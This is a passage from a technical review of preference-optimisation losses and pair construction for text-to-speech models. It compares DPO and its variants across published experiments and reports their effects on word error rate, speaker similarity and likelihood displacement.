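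| DPO | $-\log\sigma(u_w - u_l)$ | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| IPO | $(u_w - u_l - 1)^2$ | 1 | 9 |
| KTO | $a_w\,\ell_+(u_w) + a_l\,\ell_-(u_l)$ | depends on the weights | depends on the weights |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$ | depends on the starting model | depends on the starting model |
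| APO-zero | $1 - \sigma(u_w) + \sigma(u_l)$ | 1 | 0.88 |
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_l)$ | 1.39 | 2.19 |
| DPO with an SFT term | $-\log\sigma(u_w - u_l) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ | 0.69 plus the SFT term | 0.02 plus an SFT term larger by $20\lambda$ |

The IPO loss for this example is higher than it would be with no training, but only because the margin has reached 40 nats, overshooting the target of $1/\beta = 10$ nats at $\beta = 0.1$. The loss would be zero if the chosen utterance had lost 20 nats and the rejected one 30. Some versions use a target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is half as large, so a $\beta$ quoted for IPO means little without the formula.

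SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, with $\gamma$ setting the target margin in favour of the chosen utterance. Averaging removes the dependence on the number of codes, so a difference of 0.2 nats per code counts the same for 200 codes as for 3,200. Averaging does not prevent displacement, because the loss still depends on the difference between the two averages. Im and colleagues also observed falling probabilities with SimPO in text.

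The other methods act on each utterance separately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarises KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) as one loss for good responses and another for bad responses, each with its own weight. In the table, the losses are $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$, and their weights are $a_w$ and $a_l$. The good and bad responses need not belong to the same input, so a developer could use utterances labelled only as acceptable or flawed.

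APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimisation, rewards raising the probability of the chosen utterance and lowering that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. In the example, its loss has barely improved because the chosen utterance became less likely. But the sigmoid flattens at both ends, so the upward pull on the chosen utterance weakens as $u_w$ falls. At $u_w = -2$ the pull is 42% of its initial strength, and in the 3,200-code version, where $u_w = -32$, it is almost zero. APO-zero therefore resists displacement early on but does almost nothing to reverse a large one.

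Under noise contrastive alignment (NCA), by contrast, the upward pull on the chosen utterance's log-probability strengthens as that log-probability falls. At $u_w = -2$ the pull is about three times its starting value. The loss is also higher than at the start, so the example counts as a deterioration under NCA. As $u_w$ rises, the pull weakens and reaches zero at $u_w = \log 2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that allows the chosen utterance to gain about 7 nats in total, or 0.035 per token over 200 tokens. These results treat $u_w$ and $u_l$ as free variables. In a real network the two move together, so the chosen utterance's log-probability can fall even when the loss pulls it upward.

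An SFT term is the most direct way to keep the chosen utterance's probability from falling, and its strength depends on whether it is summed or averaged over tokens. In the example, it adds $20\lambda$ when summed over 200 tokens, as in the table, but only $0.1\lambda$ when averaged per token. Results with text models are mixed. Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the collapse in refusals, though selecting better pairs raised refusals further. Im and colleagues found that adding it to DPO raised average scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks for two of three models, but lowered the win rate of all three against GPT-4, from 21.7% to 4.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

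When an utterance is chosen because its words are right, the supervised term also raises the probability of everything else in the recording, including its hiss, its pauses and any flat intonation. How much this matters depends on where the chosen utterances come from.

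## Controlled experiments on where pairs come from and how many are needed

The chosen utterance in a pair can be a recording of a real speaker, the best of several samples from the model itself, or the output of another model. Three research groups compared recordings with the model's own best samples, and all three got better results from the samples, even though recordings contain no loops or skipped words and come with transcripts in every speech corpus. In one of these experiments, DPO on recordings left the model unable to read a sentence.

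### Recordings against samples

Tian, Zhang and colleagues published an early systematic study, *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (2025). They pretrained a model with 1.15 billion parameters on about 55,000 hours of English speech. Its codec produces 50 frames per second with eight codes per frame, and the DPO loss covers every code. All the pairs came from LibriSpeech, 960 hours of read English already in the pretraining data, so any improvement had to come from the comparisons rather than new speech. For each text and three-second voice prompt, the model generated ten utterances.

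In one set of runs, Tian and colleagues used the recording as the chosen utterance and a random sample from the model as the rejected one. In another, they ranked the model's ten samples by speaker similarity and used the top fifth as chosen and the bottom fifth as rejected. Because they had found DPO sensitive to the number of updates, they made the batches large enough that one pass over the corpus took only 350 updates. Pairs of samples gave better results than pairs with a recording at all three values of β (1, 0.1 and 0.01).

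The training statistics suggest why. Tian and colleagues tracked the win rate, the share of pairs with a positive margin. When recordings were the chosen side, the win rate reached 99.8% after 20 updates, about 6% of a pass over the data. The model can hardly have learned much about good speech by then. It had picked up some difference that separates nearly every recording from nearly every sample, and once the margins were positive and growing, the loss provided little signal for learning anything else.

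With samples on both sides and β at 0.01, they then varied the score that ranks the samples:

| Samples ranked by | WER (%) | Speaker similarity | Predicted MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no DPO) | 4.5 | 0.635 | 3.80 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.5 | 0.668 | 3.95 |
| WER | 3.6 | 0.653 | 3.95 |
| Predicted MOS | 3.3 | 0.649 | 4.25 |
| All three | 3.1 | 0.663 | 4.20 |
| All three, after supervised training on the chosen samples | 3.0 | 0.667 | 4.23 |
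| (real recordings) | 1.8 | 0.625 | 4.08 |

Ranking samples by any of the scores improved all three measures, but ranking by WER alone left a higher WER than ranking by anything else. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because word errors are local, while DPO treats the utterance as a whole. Ties may also contribute, since WER cannot rank error-free samples against each other.

The tuned model scores above real recordings on speaker similarity and predicted MOS. The recordings are by definition in the right voice, so scoring above them on similarity cannot simply mean a better copy. Tian and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with three networks that had not been used to choose the pairs. WER fell from 5.0% to 3.2% and speaker similarity rose from 0.655 to 0.679. Predicted MOS rose by only 0.10 on DNSMOS, compared with 0.43 on UTMOS, the network that had ranked the samples. This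 hints that part of the gain is specific to UTMOS, although the two networks may also differ in sensitivity. On VCTK, a corpus not used in pretraining or DPO, WER was already 1.6% and fell to 1.5%. All of these measures are automatic.

The best value of β was 0.01, but Vu and colleagues, in experiments with expert recordings, saw far more damage at 0.01 than at 0.1. The number of codes may explain much of the difference between the two results, because β = 0.01 with eight codes per frame corresponds to about 0.08 with one.

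Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens made the results less sensitive to β, but no run with this correction matched the best run without it. The correction also had little effect on duration, since the model's utterances were 4.1% longer than the recordings when it was applied and 5.1% longer when it was not. Both increases were far smaller than the doubling in length that Park and colleagues saw in text.

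### Laughter, sighs and a collapse

*Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, by Haoyang Li and colleagues, makes the same comparison on Mandarin sentences with tags for laughter, coughs, sighs and other non-verbal sounds. Li and colleagues started from CosyVoice 2, a half-billion-parameter model, after four epochs of supervised training on 573 hours of speech with 18 kinds of tag. For preference training, they took about 100 hours of the same data, favouring sentences with rare tags, and generated eight candidates per input.

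A recogniser that transcribes both words and tags scored the candidates. The error rate treats each tag as one more symbol in the sentence, so a missing laugh costs as much as a missing syllable. Before preference training, this combined error was 3.47% on test sentences with one tag each. After DPO it depended almost entirely on the pairs:

| Chosen | Rejected | Error after DPO (%) | Error after DPO with an SFT term (%) |
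|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Worst sample | 93.42 | 9.43 |
| Recording or best sample, whichever has fewer errors | Worst sample | 65.18 | 7.64 |
| Best sample | Speech without non-verbal sounds | 22.95 | 3.68 |
| Best sample | Worst sample | 2.59 | 3.03 |

An error of 93% means almost nothing in the output matched the text. Adding the SFT term prevented this, but training on pairs that used recordings still nearly tripled the model's original error. The error fell below its starting point only when the pairs consisted of the model's own best and worst samples.

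When the rejected side was speech without non-verbal sounds, the error rose to 22.95%, even though the model generated both utterances in each pair. Li and colleagues explain that the starting model rarely leaves out a laugh or a sigh, so such speech is a poor example of its mistakes. A broader possible explanation is that a consistent difference between the two sides raises the error. Every rejected utterance in that set lacks the non-verbal sounds that most chosen ones contain, and pairing recordings with generated speech would also create a consistent difference.

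DPO on pairs of the best and worst samples cut the tag error from 32.78% to 21.33% and the word error from 2.74% to 2.09%, while speaker similarity and predicted quality barely changed. Supervised training without rejected examples raised the combined error slightly, to 3.62%. The choice of score had a smaller effect than the choice of pairs. Scoring with an ordinary recogniser that ignores tags still lowered the combined error to 2.95%. Counting each tag as ten symbols lowered the tag error further, to 18.11%, but raised the word error to 2.52%, still below the initial 2.74%.

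Listeners confirmed a small gain in accuracy but not in naturalness. Eleven native speakers compared a DPO model with the supervised one on 391 sentences that each contained at least two non-verbal sounds, with five judgements per sentence. The samples for this DPO model were ranked partly by predicted MOS. On the accuracy of the non-verbal sounds, listeners preferred the DPO model in 17.4% of judgements and the supervised model in 14.0%, and called the rest ties. They preferred the DPO model by 9.5% to 7.1% on the accuracy of the words, but the supervised model by 34.9% to 34.5% on overall naturalness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, had rated naturalness at 2.97 out of 5 for the DPO model and 2.37 for the supervised one.

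### Why recordings are easy to tell from model output

Recorded and generated speech differ in their tokens even when both sound fine. In *SpeechAlign*, Dong Zhang, Zhaowei Li and colleagues (2024) fed a speech model the tokens of 1,000 recordings and the tokens it had generated for the same texts. They averaged the model's internal representations over each utterance and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The recordings and the generated utterances formed two separate clusters.

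*MSpoofTTS* (Zhao, Vu and Wang, 2026) measured the gap using small classifiers that distinguish recordings from the output of NeuTTS, a pretrained speech model, based on tokens alone. With 50 consecutive tokens, the classifier scored a random recorded excerpt above a random generated one 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 10 tokens, the figure was 68%. DPO compares whole utterances, which are usually hundreds of tokens long, so the difference between recorded and generated speech should be even clearer.

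Part of the difference between recordings and the model's own samples comes from how the software draws tokens. Li and colleagues' sampler, for example, normally restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If the model's probabilities were accurate, this limit alone would almost always rule out up to a tenth of the tokens in a recording, or up to 20 in an utterance of 200. A recording also carries the breath, room echo and microphone noise of its original session, and the encoder turns these into tokens to which the model may assign low probability.

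None of this identifies the words the model misread. The rejected samples are the model's own ordinary output, so the quickest way to widen the margin is to make tokens typical of that output less likely everywhere, including in words the model reads well. The loss falls regardless of which tokens gain the lost probability. This would explain why the error can reach 93% while the loss keeps improving. The explanation is an inference from the form of the loss, and measuring the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected samples during such a run would test it.

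### Where recordings helped

Dong Zhang and colleagues set out to reduce the gap between recordings and generated samples. In their system, an autoregressive model generates the codes of the first codebook, and a second network fills in the other seven. The second network had learned only from codes taken from recordings. It reconstructed speech with a WER of 5.9% from such codes, but 7.2% from codes generated by the autoregressive model. Making the autoregressive model's output more like recordings should therefore help the second network, apart from any effect on how well the model reads the text.

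They paired 50,000 LibriSpeech recordings with one sample each and trained the first stage with DPO. They then generated new samples with the tuned model, kept the recordings as the chosen side, and trained again. Listeners rated quality on a scale from 1 to 5, with six ratings per item:

| *SpeechAlign* model | WER (%) | Speaker similarity | Listeners' quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.2 | 0.87 | 3.20 |
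| After round 1 | 6.7 | 0.88 | 3.20 |
| After round 2 | 6.2 | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| After round 3 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 3.73 |
| Supervised training on the same recordings instead | 8.0 | 0.88 | 3.07 |

The gains cannot come only from more exposure to the recordings, because supervised training on them made WER worse. After DPO, the two clusters had also merged into one. But the study includes no DPO runs on pairs where both sides are samples, so it doesn't show that recordings were the better choice, even in this system.

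Several features might explain why this model improved when Li and colleagues' collapsed. It started out weaker, and recordings scored 4.0% on the same WER test, so they were better read than its samples. DPO also applied only to the first codebook, which leaves out much of the fine acoustic detail. Finally, Dong Zhang and colleagues print the DPO loss without β, which is equivalent to β = 1. With β = 1, the loss on a pair drops below 0.01 once the margin reaches 5 nats, compared with 50 nats at β = 0.1, so pairs that are easy to separate stop influencing the model almost immediately. However, a large β does not make recordings the better source, since they also trailed samples at β = 1 in Tian and colleagues' runs.

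Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025), in *Koel-TTS*, tried both sources and found that recordings made DPO less effective. They give the same reason, that tokens from recordings follow a fundamentally different distribution. Their final recipe uses only samples from the model. They combined 50,000 ordinary sentences with 800 difficult ones, full of repeated words and alliteration, and paired each difficult sentence with ten voices, for 58,000 inputs in all. The model generated six samples per input. They ranked one sample above another if it was better on CER or speaker similarity and no worse on the other, and used CER to break the remaining ties. They took the top sample as chosen and the bottom sample as rejected, and dropped the pair if the chosen sample was worse on either score.

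On unseen speakers, DPO with these pairs reduced CER from 2.68% to 0.89% and raised speaker similarity from 0.637 to 0.667. The 95% confidence interval for CER, over five repetitions of the test, narrowed from ±1.13 points to ±0.15, so much of the gain may come from eliminating occasional severe errors. The result also qualifies Tian and colleagues' doubts about WER as a ranking score, because an error rate works well alongside a second score that can separate samples with equal error rates.

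### Pairs from other models

If any difference in origin were harmful, pairs from another model should also cause trouble. Xueyao Zhang, Yuancheng Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment* with INTP, a dataset of about 250,000 pairs from three models: ARS, which is autoregressive, and F5-TTS and MaskGCT, which are not. For each input, they drew several samples with varied settings and paired the best with the worst by WER. About half the pairs compare samples from the same model, and the rest compare samples from different models.

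The following results are for ARS, averaged over ordinary sentences, tongue twisters and repetitive texts, sentences that mix English and Chinese, and voice prompts in a different language from the text:

| Pairs used to tune ARS | Number of pairs | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.47 |
| ARS samples only | 40,732 | 16.90 |
| F5-TTS samples only | 39,532 | 16.56 |
| MaskGCT samples only | 42,897 | 16.37 |
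| All pairs within one model | 123,161 | 16.24 |
| All pairs across models | 128,350 | 16.74 |
| Everything | 251,511 | 15.41 |

Samples from the other two models worked at least as well as the model's own. This fits the idea that the hazard is a consistent difference between preferred and rejected utterances. With recordings, an utterance's origin always predicts its label. Origin doesn't predict the label when both utterances come from MaskGCT, and predicts it only weakly in pairs across models, because each model wins some of the comparisons.

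The pairs also improved models that had not contributed to them. CosyVoice 2's average WER fell from 13.09% to 10.56%, and the share of its utterances that listeners judged correctly read rose from 82.5% to 93.0%. Most of the benefit depends on including the rejected samples. Supervised training of ARS on the chosen samples of the ordinary sentences reduced WER to 22.32%, while DPO on the same samples and their rejected partners reduced it to 16.76%.

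Some of the rejected utterances came from deliberately misleading text. To make a model misread "A panda eats shoots and leaves", the researchers had it read "A pan duh eights shots n leafs" and paired the result with a correct reading. These pairs brought the average WER down to 16.05%, slightly lower than pairs chosen by WER did. Pairs made by changing only the punctuation were less useful (18.37%).

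*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes another variant, in which a teacher model generates the chosen utterance and the student model being trained generates the rejected one. This creates the same risk as using recordings, because the source of each utterance always matches its label. Before a pair enters the dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks that the teacher's version is more expressive and better suited to the text. This protects against wrong labels but does not remove any token patterns that distinguish the teacher from the student.

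DPO can make a model worse even when the preference pairs come from its own samples. In *Beyond Labeled Datasets*, Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi tuned XTTSv2, an open multilingual speech model, without human transcripts. They transcribed recordings automatically, fine-tuned the model on them, and generated ten samples per input with the fine-tuned model. They then applied DPO to both the original and the fine-tuned model, using pairs built from those samples. On VCTK, the original model's WER improved from 2.0% to 1.4%, while the fine-tuned model's WER rose from 5.5% to 27.3% and its predicted MOS dropped from 3.63 to 2.66. On LJ Speech, a single-speaker audiobook corpus, the original model's WER improved from 7.1% to 4.3% and the fine-tuned model's rose from 6.4% to 11.0%.

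Their explanation is that fine-tuning narrows the range of speech a model can generate, which gives DPO less variety to work with. This cannot fully explain the result, because Li and colleagues' model had also been fine-tuned before it generated its own pairs, and it improved. Another possible factor is that training can only lower the average log-probability a model assigns to samples it generated beforehand. The original XTTSv2 did not have this limit because its pairs came from the fine-tuned version. It could make both samples in a pair more likely, in effect learning from the fine-tuned version's speech. Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi saw no sign of divergence in their training losses.

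Adding 15,000 sentences written by a language model had mixed effects. The original model's predicted MOS on VCTK rose further, from 4.01 to 4.11. The fine-tuned version's WER fell to 8.7% on VCTK but rose to 22.4% on LJ Speech. In a listening test, listeners found no significant difference between the original model after DPO on this larger set and a model fine-tuned on human transcripts. They rated the fine-tuned version after DPO clearly worse at matching the speaker, by 0.88 on a scale from −3 to 3. With only 73 to 83 ratings per comparison, the test could easily have missed a small difference.

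### How different the two samples should be

Researchers disagree about how far apart the chosen and rejected samples should be. Hussain and colleagues take the best and the worst of six samples because they found strong contrasts help DPO. Xueyao Zhang and colleagues also discard pairs whose WERs are too close. Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi take the second-best and second-worst of ten, so that the preference is not too obvious.

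Labels are more reliable when the two samples' scores differ widely, and reliable labels become scarce as models improve. When listeners checked pairs that INTP's method had built from CosyVoice 2's readings of ordinary sentences, they judged all of the chosen samples correct, but also 75% of the rejected ones. In most pairs, then, the recogniser had ranked two correct readings. For ARS, a weaker model, listeners judged 73.0% of the chosen samples and 45.7% of the rejected ones correct.

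Generating more candidates is one way to find a real error. If 5% of a model's samples contain an error, a set of six includes at least one flawed sample 26% of the time, and a set of ten does 40% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster on difficult texts. Using those texts therefore produces useful pairs from fewer candidates, as long as they resemble what the model will have to read.

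### How many pairs

Tian and colleagues reduced their training data from 960 hours to 100, 10 and 1 hour, the last of which contained 258 examples. They kept the number of updates the same and tried both the original batch size and a tenth of it with each subset. All six runs came close to the full-data result. The original batch size gave slightly better speaker similarity and predicted MOS.

Experiments with larger sets also show quickly diminishing returns. Dong Zhang and colleagues saw clear gains from 50,000 pairs, but 250,000 pairs gave no further improvement. In the INTP results, the first 40,000 or so pairs reduced WER by about 8 points, and expanding the set to 251,511 pairs reduced it by only another 1 to 1.5 points. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) uses only a few hundred pairs per round, labelled by human listeners, for prosody in Korean call-centre speech.

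| Study | Chosen and rejected | Candidates per input | Data | Passes over the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Best and worst samples | 10 | 960 hours | 1 | WER 4.5% → 3.1% |
| Tian and colleagues | Best and worst samples | 10 | 1 hour (258 examples) | roughly 100 or 1,000 | Close to the full set |
| Li and colleagues | Best and worst samples | 8 | about 100 hours | 1 | Combined error 3.47% → 2.59% |
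| Li and colleagues | Recording and worst sample | 8 | about 100 hours | 1 | Combined error 3.47% → 93.42% |
| *SpeechAlign*, round 1 | Recording and sample | 1 | 50,000 pairs | about 5 | WER 7.2% → 6.7% |
| Hussain and colleagues | Best and worst samples | 6 | up to 58,000 pairs | about 4, possibly fewer | CER 2.68% → 0.89% |
| Xueyao Zhang and colleagues, ARS | Best and worst samples of three models | several | 251,511 pairs | – | WER 24.47% → 15.41% |
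| Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi, VCTK | Second-best and second-worst samples of a fine-tuned version | 10 | up to about 44,000 inputs | – | WER 2.0% → 1.4% |

The number of passes in the 1-hour runs follows from the batch size. Training on 960 hours took 350 updates, or about 2.7 hours of speech per update, so at full batch size the model went through the single hour almost three times in every update. The count for *SpeechAlign* is based on 2,000 updates of 128 pairs, and the count for Hussain and colleagues on a maximum of 4,000 updates of 64 pairs, from which they kept the checkpoint with the best validation scores.

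The 1-hour result may depend heavily on an easy setting. The pairs and the main test both consist of clean, read English from LibriSpeech, a corpus also used in the model's pretraining. Tian and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a general shift of probability back towards the likeliest tokens, which a few hundred examples might well be enough to teach. The unchanged test scores don't show whether this happened.

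Faults specific to certain texts are better corrected by training on examples of those texts. When Xueyao Zhang and colleagues tuned ARS on ordinary sentences, its WER on tongue twisters and repetitive texts fell from 20.03% to 17.41%. Tuning it instead on about the same number of pairs built from repetitive texts lowered the WER to 12.88%. An hour of speech would also be little data for Li and colleagues' task, because 258 examples divided among 18 kinds of non-verbal sound leave about 14 for each, with fewer for rare sounds.

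Label quality also matters more in a small set. If a strong model's rejected samples contain an audible misreading only a quarter of the time, as listeners found for CosyVoice 2, then 258 pairs include about 65 real errors. Tian and colleagues ranked samples by three scores, which may reduce this problem, since two samples with the same words can still differ in voice or recording quality. But their 258 examples could therefore improve the scores without teaching the model much about pronunciation.

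### Extra passes and further rounds

More training on the same pairs can undo the benefit. In Li and colleagues' best setting, the combined error was 2.59% after one epoch and 31.32% after two. Word error rose most, from 2.09% to 30.83%. Adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 prevented the collapse, with combined errors of 3.03%, 3.25% and 3.29% after the first, second and third epochs. The term also weakened the improvement, so plain DPO gives the better model only if training stops at the right time.

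Tian and colleagues' 1-hour runs repeated the same examples about a hundred times or more without such a collapse. The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of how much training a model can take before it collapses. The limit depends on how far the updates move the model from the reference model, which in turn depends on their number and size. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ in *SpeechAlign*, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Tian and colleagues, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for Hussain and colleagues. Li and colleagues' higher rate could explain the early collapse, but the studies also differ in model, codec and batch size. The advice to train for one epoch should be read alongside the learning rate and batch size that produced it.

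Generating fresh pairs from the tuned model did not reliably help either, although it avoids repetition. Tian and colleagues generated new samples with the model they had tuned on 100 hours, then ran DPO again. WER rose from 3.1% to 5.1%, worse than the 4.5% before any preference training. Speaker similarity dropped from 0.663 to 0.631, and predicted MOS from 4.22 to 3.95. Several further attempts brought no improvement, and the researchers describe the procedure as fragile.

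Other groups had more success with a second round. Xueyao Zhang and colleagues tuned Ints, a speech model built on a 3.8-billion-parameter text model, first on INTP and then on pairs made from its own new samples. Average WER fell from 11.97% to 7.96% in the first round and to 7.10% in the second. The *SpeechAlign* model improved for three rounds and got worse in the fourth. Dong Zhang and colleagues suggest that by then its samples had become too similar to the recordings for DPO to learn from the difference.

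How often the tuned model still misread the second-round texts could explain all three cases. Tian and colleagues returned to ordinary audiobook sentences, on which their tuned model already made few mistakes, so many of the new pairs may have contrasted two good readings. Xueyao Zhang and colleagues chose difficult texts for the second round, where errors were still common. If this is right, a second round on LibriSpeech should work when limited to texts that the tuned model still misreads.

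## Controlled experiments on the loss function with the pairs held fixed

Recordings of real speakers worked poorly as the chosen utterances under DPO, partly because of the loss itself. Vu and colleagues trained the same speech model on the same recordings with four losses. DPO increased the share of misread words, while two of the alternatives, APO-zero and NCA, slightly reduced it.

The experiments used two student models, CosyVoice, which has 300 million parameters, and GPT-SoVITS, another open voice-cloning system. The chosen utterance in each pair was either a recording from LibriTTS, a corpus of English audiobooks, or a reading of the same text by Qwen3-TTS. The rejected utterance was an unranked sample from the student. Training made two passes over about 36,000 pairs and changed only the autoregressive part of each student. The test sentences, all in English and four to ten seconds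 long, came from LibriTTS and a separate benchmark, SEED TTS Eval.

The fourth loss was weighted preference optimisation (WPO). It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

$$a = \bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\;\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

where $\bar\pi_\theta$ is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Pairs that resemble what the model would currently generate therefore count for more. The optimiser treats $a$ as a constant, so training can't reduce the loss just by shrinking the weight.

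### What happened when β fell

With recordings as the chosen side, Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice at two values of β:

| Loss | β | WER, LibriTTS (%) | WER, SEED (%) | Speaker similarity, LibriTTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 3.87 | 4.27 | 0.731 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59 | 6.33 | 0.706 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78 | 63.02 | 0.611 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81 | 6.58 | 0.708 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57 | 49.08 | 0.559 |
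| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73 | 3.70 | 0.730 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 0.731 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76 | 3.74 | 0.732 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67 | 3.39 | 0.730 |

DPO did moderate damage at β = 0.1 and ruined the model at β = 0.01, where WPO's weighting gave little protection. Results for APO-zero and NCA hardly changed between the two values. Their gains over the untrained model are only 0.1 to 0.2 points on LibriTTS and are reported without confidence intervals, so the safe conclusion is that these two losses did no harm. The damage from DPO and WPO at β = 0.01 is far too large to be noise.

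Testing two values of β is not enough to establish a safe range for any loss, and the same value does not have an equally strong effect in different losses. Vu and colleagues also did not train on the student's own best samples, so it is still unknown whether NCA with recordings would match DPO with ranked samples, the combination that did best in the experiments on pairs.

### Following fixed utterances through training

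To see what each loss did to the model's probabilities, Vu and colleagues used probes. These are utterances that stay the same throughout: for each of 1,000 inputs, one from the source of the chosen side and one sampled from the student before any preference training. After training, the software runs each probe through the model and records the change in log-probability per token,

$$\delta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)}{\lvert y \rvert},$$

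where $\pi_0$ is the untrained student. Since the probes never change, their scores are comparable between runs that used different training pairs.

| Loss | β | Recordings (nats per token) | Student's earlier samples (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.1 | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| WPO | 0.01 | −3.467 | −8.446 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | +0.083 | −0.516 |
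| APO-zero | 0.01 | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| NCA | 0.01 | +0.061 | −7.078 |

Likelihood displacement therefore occurs in speech. None of the probe recordings gained probability under DPO or WPO at either β, whereas at least 96% did under APO-zero and NCA.

CosyVoice's tokeniser has a single codebook of 4,096 entries (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *CosyVoice*), so guessing uniformly at random would give a negative log-likelihood of log 4,096, or 8.3 nats per token. Before DPO, CosyVoice averaged 2.7 nats per token on recorded speech and 2.5 on its own output. After DPO at β = 0.01, the averages were 6.2 and 24.8. The model was by then not much better than chance at predicting real speech, and it gave its own earlier output far less probability than chance would.

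Yet a model can still produce good speech after the probability of the student's own samples falls sharply. APO-zero at β = 0.01 lowered this probability more than WPO did, but its WER was 3.77%, compared with 25.57% for WPO. A model can presumably read a sentence just as well with different tokens, as long as it still gives natural speech a reasonable probability. In these runs, the change in probability on the recordings distinguished good outcomes from bad ones much better than the change on the samples.

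The probe results are also consistent with the loss formulas. For an utterance of 200 tokens, the DPO figures imply a margin of about 220 nats at β = 0.1 and 3,770 nats at β = 0.01, or 22 and 38 when multiplied by β. Cutting β to a tenth thus let the margin grow seventeenfold before the scaled margin reached a similar size. NCA should stop raising the likelihood of a chosen utterance of that length after a gain of about 0.035 nats per token at β = 0.1, and the measured gain was 0.033. Utterances vary in length, so the match is partly luck. At β = 0.01 the limit is ten times higher, and the measured gain was well below it, at 0.061 nats per token.

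### Better speech from less likely targets

With Qwen3-TTS in place of the recordings, the link between likelihood and quality broke down. All the results below are at β = 0.1:

| Student | Chosen speech | Loss | Change on chosen-side probes (nats per token) | WER, LibriTTS (%) | WER, SEED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 3.87 → 4.59 | 4.27 → 6.33 |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | DPO | −0.318 | 3.87 → 3.27 | 4.27 → 2.60 |
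| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | APO-zero | +0.152 | 3.87 → 3.32 | 4.27 → 2.65 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Recordings | DPO | −0.685 | 9.50 → 18.12 | 4.27 → 5.25 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Recordings | APO-zero | +0.138 | 9.50 → 11.78 | 4.27 → 3.83 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | DPO | −0.033 | 9.50 → 7.54 | 4.27 → 4.46 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | APO-zero | +0.235 | 9.50 → 6.73 | 4.27 → 4.00 |

In the first two rows, DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen speech by almost the same amount, but CosyVoice got worse with recordings and better with Qwen3-TTS. With GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero made the recordings more likely, but the model misread more of the LibriTTS sentences, though fewer of the SEED ones. A developer who watched only the likelihood of the chosen utterances could therefore reject a good CosyVoice model and accept a worse GPT-SoVITS one.

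The loss also mattered much less when the chosen samples were good. On Qwen3-TTS speech, CosyVoice's LibriTTS WER after training ranged only from 3.22% with WPO to 3.62% with NCA, and DPO gave the lowest SEED score of the four losses. Results for text are similar. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), which introduced APO-zero, compared KTO with an unpaired version of APO-zero and found that each dataset had a clear winner, but neither loss won on all of them. CosyVoice read more accurately after training on Qwen3-TTS speech, but its speaker similarity fell slightly under DPO, from 0.731 to 0.712, while NCA left it unchanged.

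The weighting of pairs complicates the comparison between the two sources. With each loss, Vu and colleagues weighted every pair by $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the chosen utterance's geometric mean token probability divided by that of the student's sample, capped at 1. A typical recording was slightly less likely than the student's own speech, which gives $s \approx 0.8$ and a weight of about 0.63. But CosyVoice assigned Qwen3-TTS speech a higher probability than its own samples, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.26 nats per token against 2.53. For such a pair, $s$ is 1 and the weight is zero. If individual pairs resembled the averages, many of the Qwen3-TTS pairs had no effect on training, and the improvement came from the minority in which the Qwen3-TTS speech was less likely than CosyVoice's own sample. The weighting probably did not drive the results, since DPO reached a WER of 4.1% with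 equal weights and 4.3% with these in a separate comparison.

### What re-encoding does to a recording

The student can learn from a recording only what is preserved when the recording is converted into the student's tokens. Vu and colleagues checked this by encoding both kinds of chosen speech, recordings and Qwen3-TTS output, with CosyVoice's tokeniser, then decoding them and scoring the result. The recordings lost most of their WER advantage over CosyVoice's own output. Qwen3-TTS output kept nearly all of its advantage, with its WER rising from 2.7% to 2.9%, compared with 4.2% for CosyVoice's own samples.

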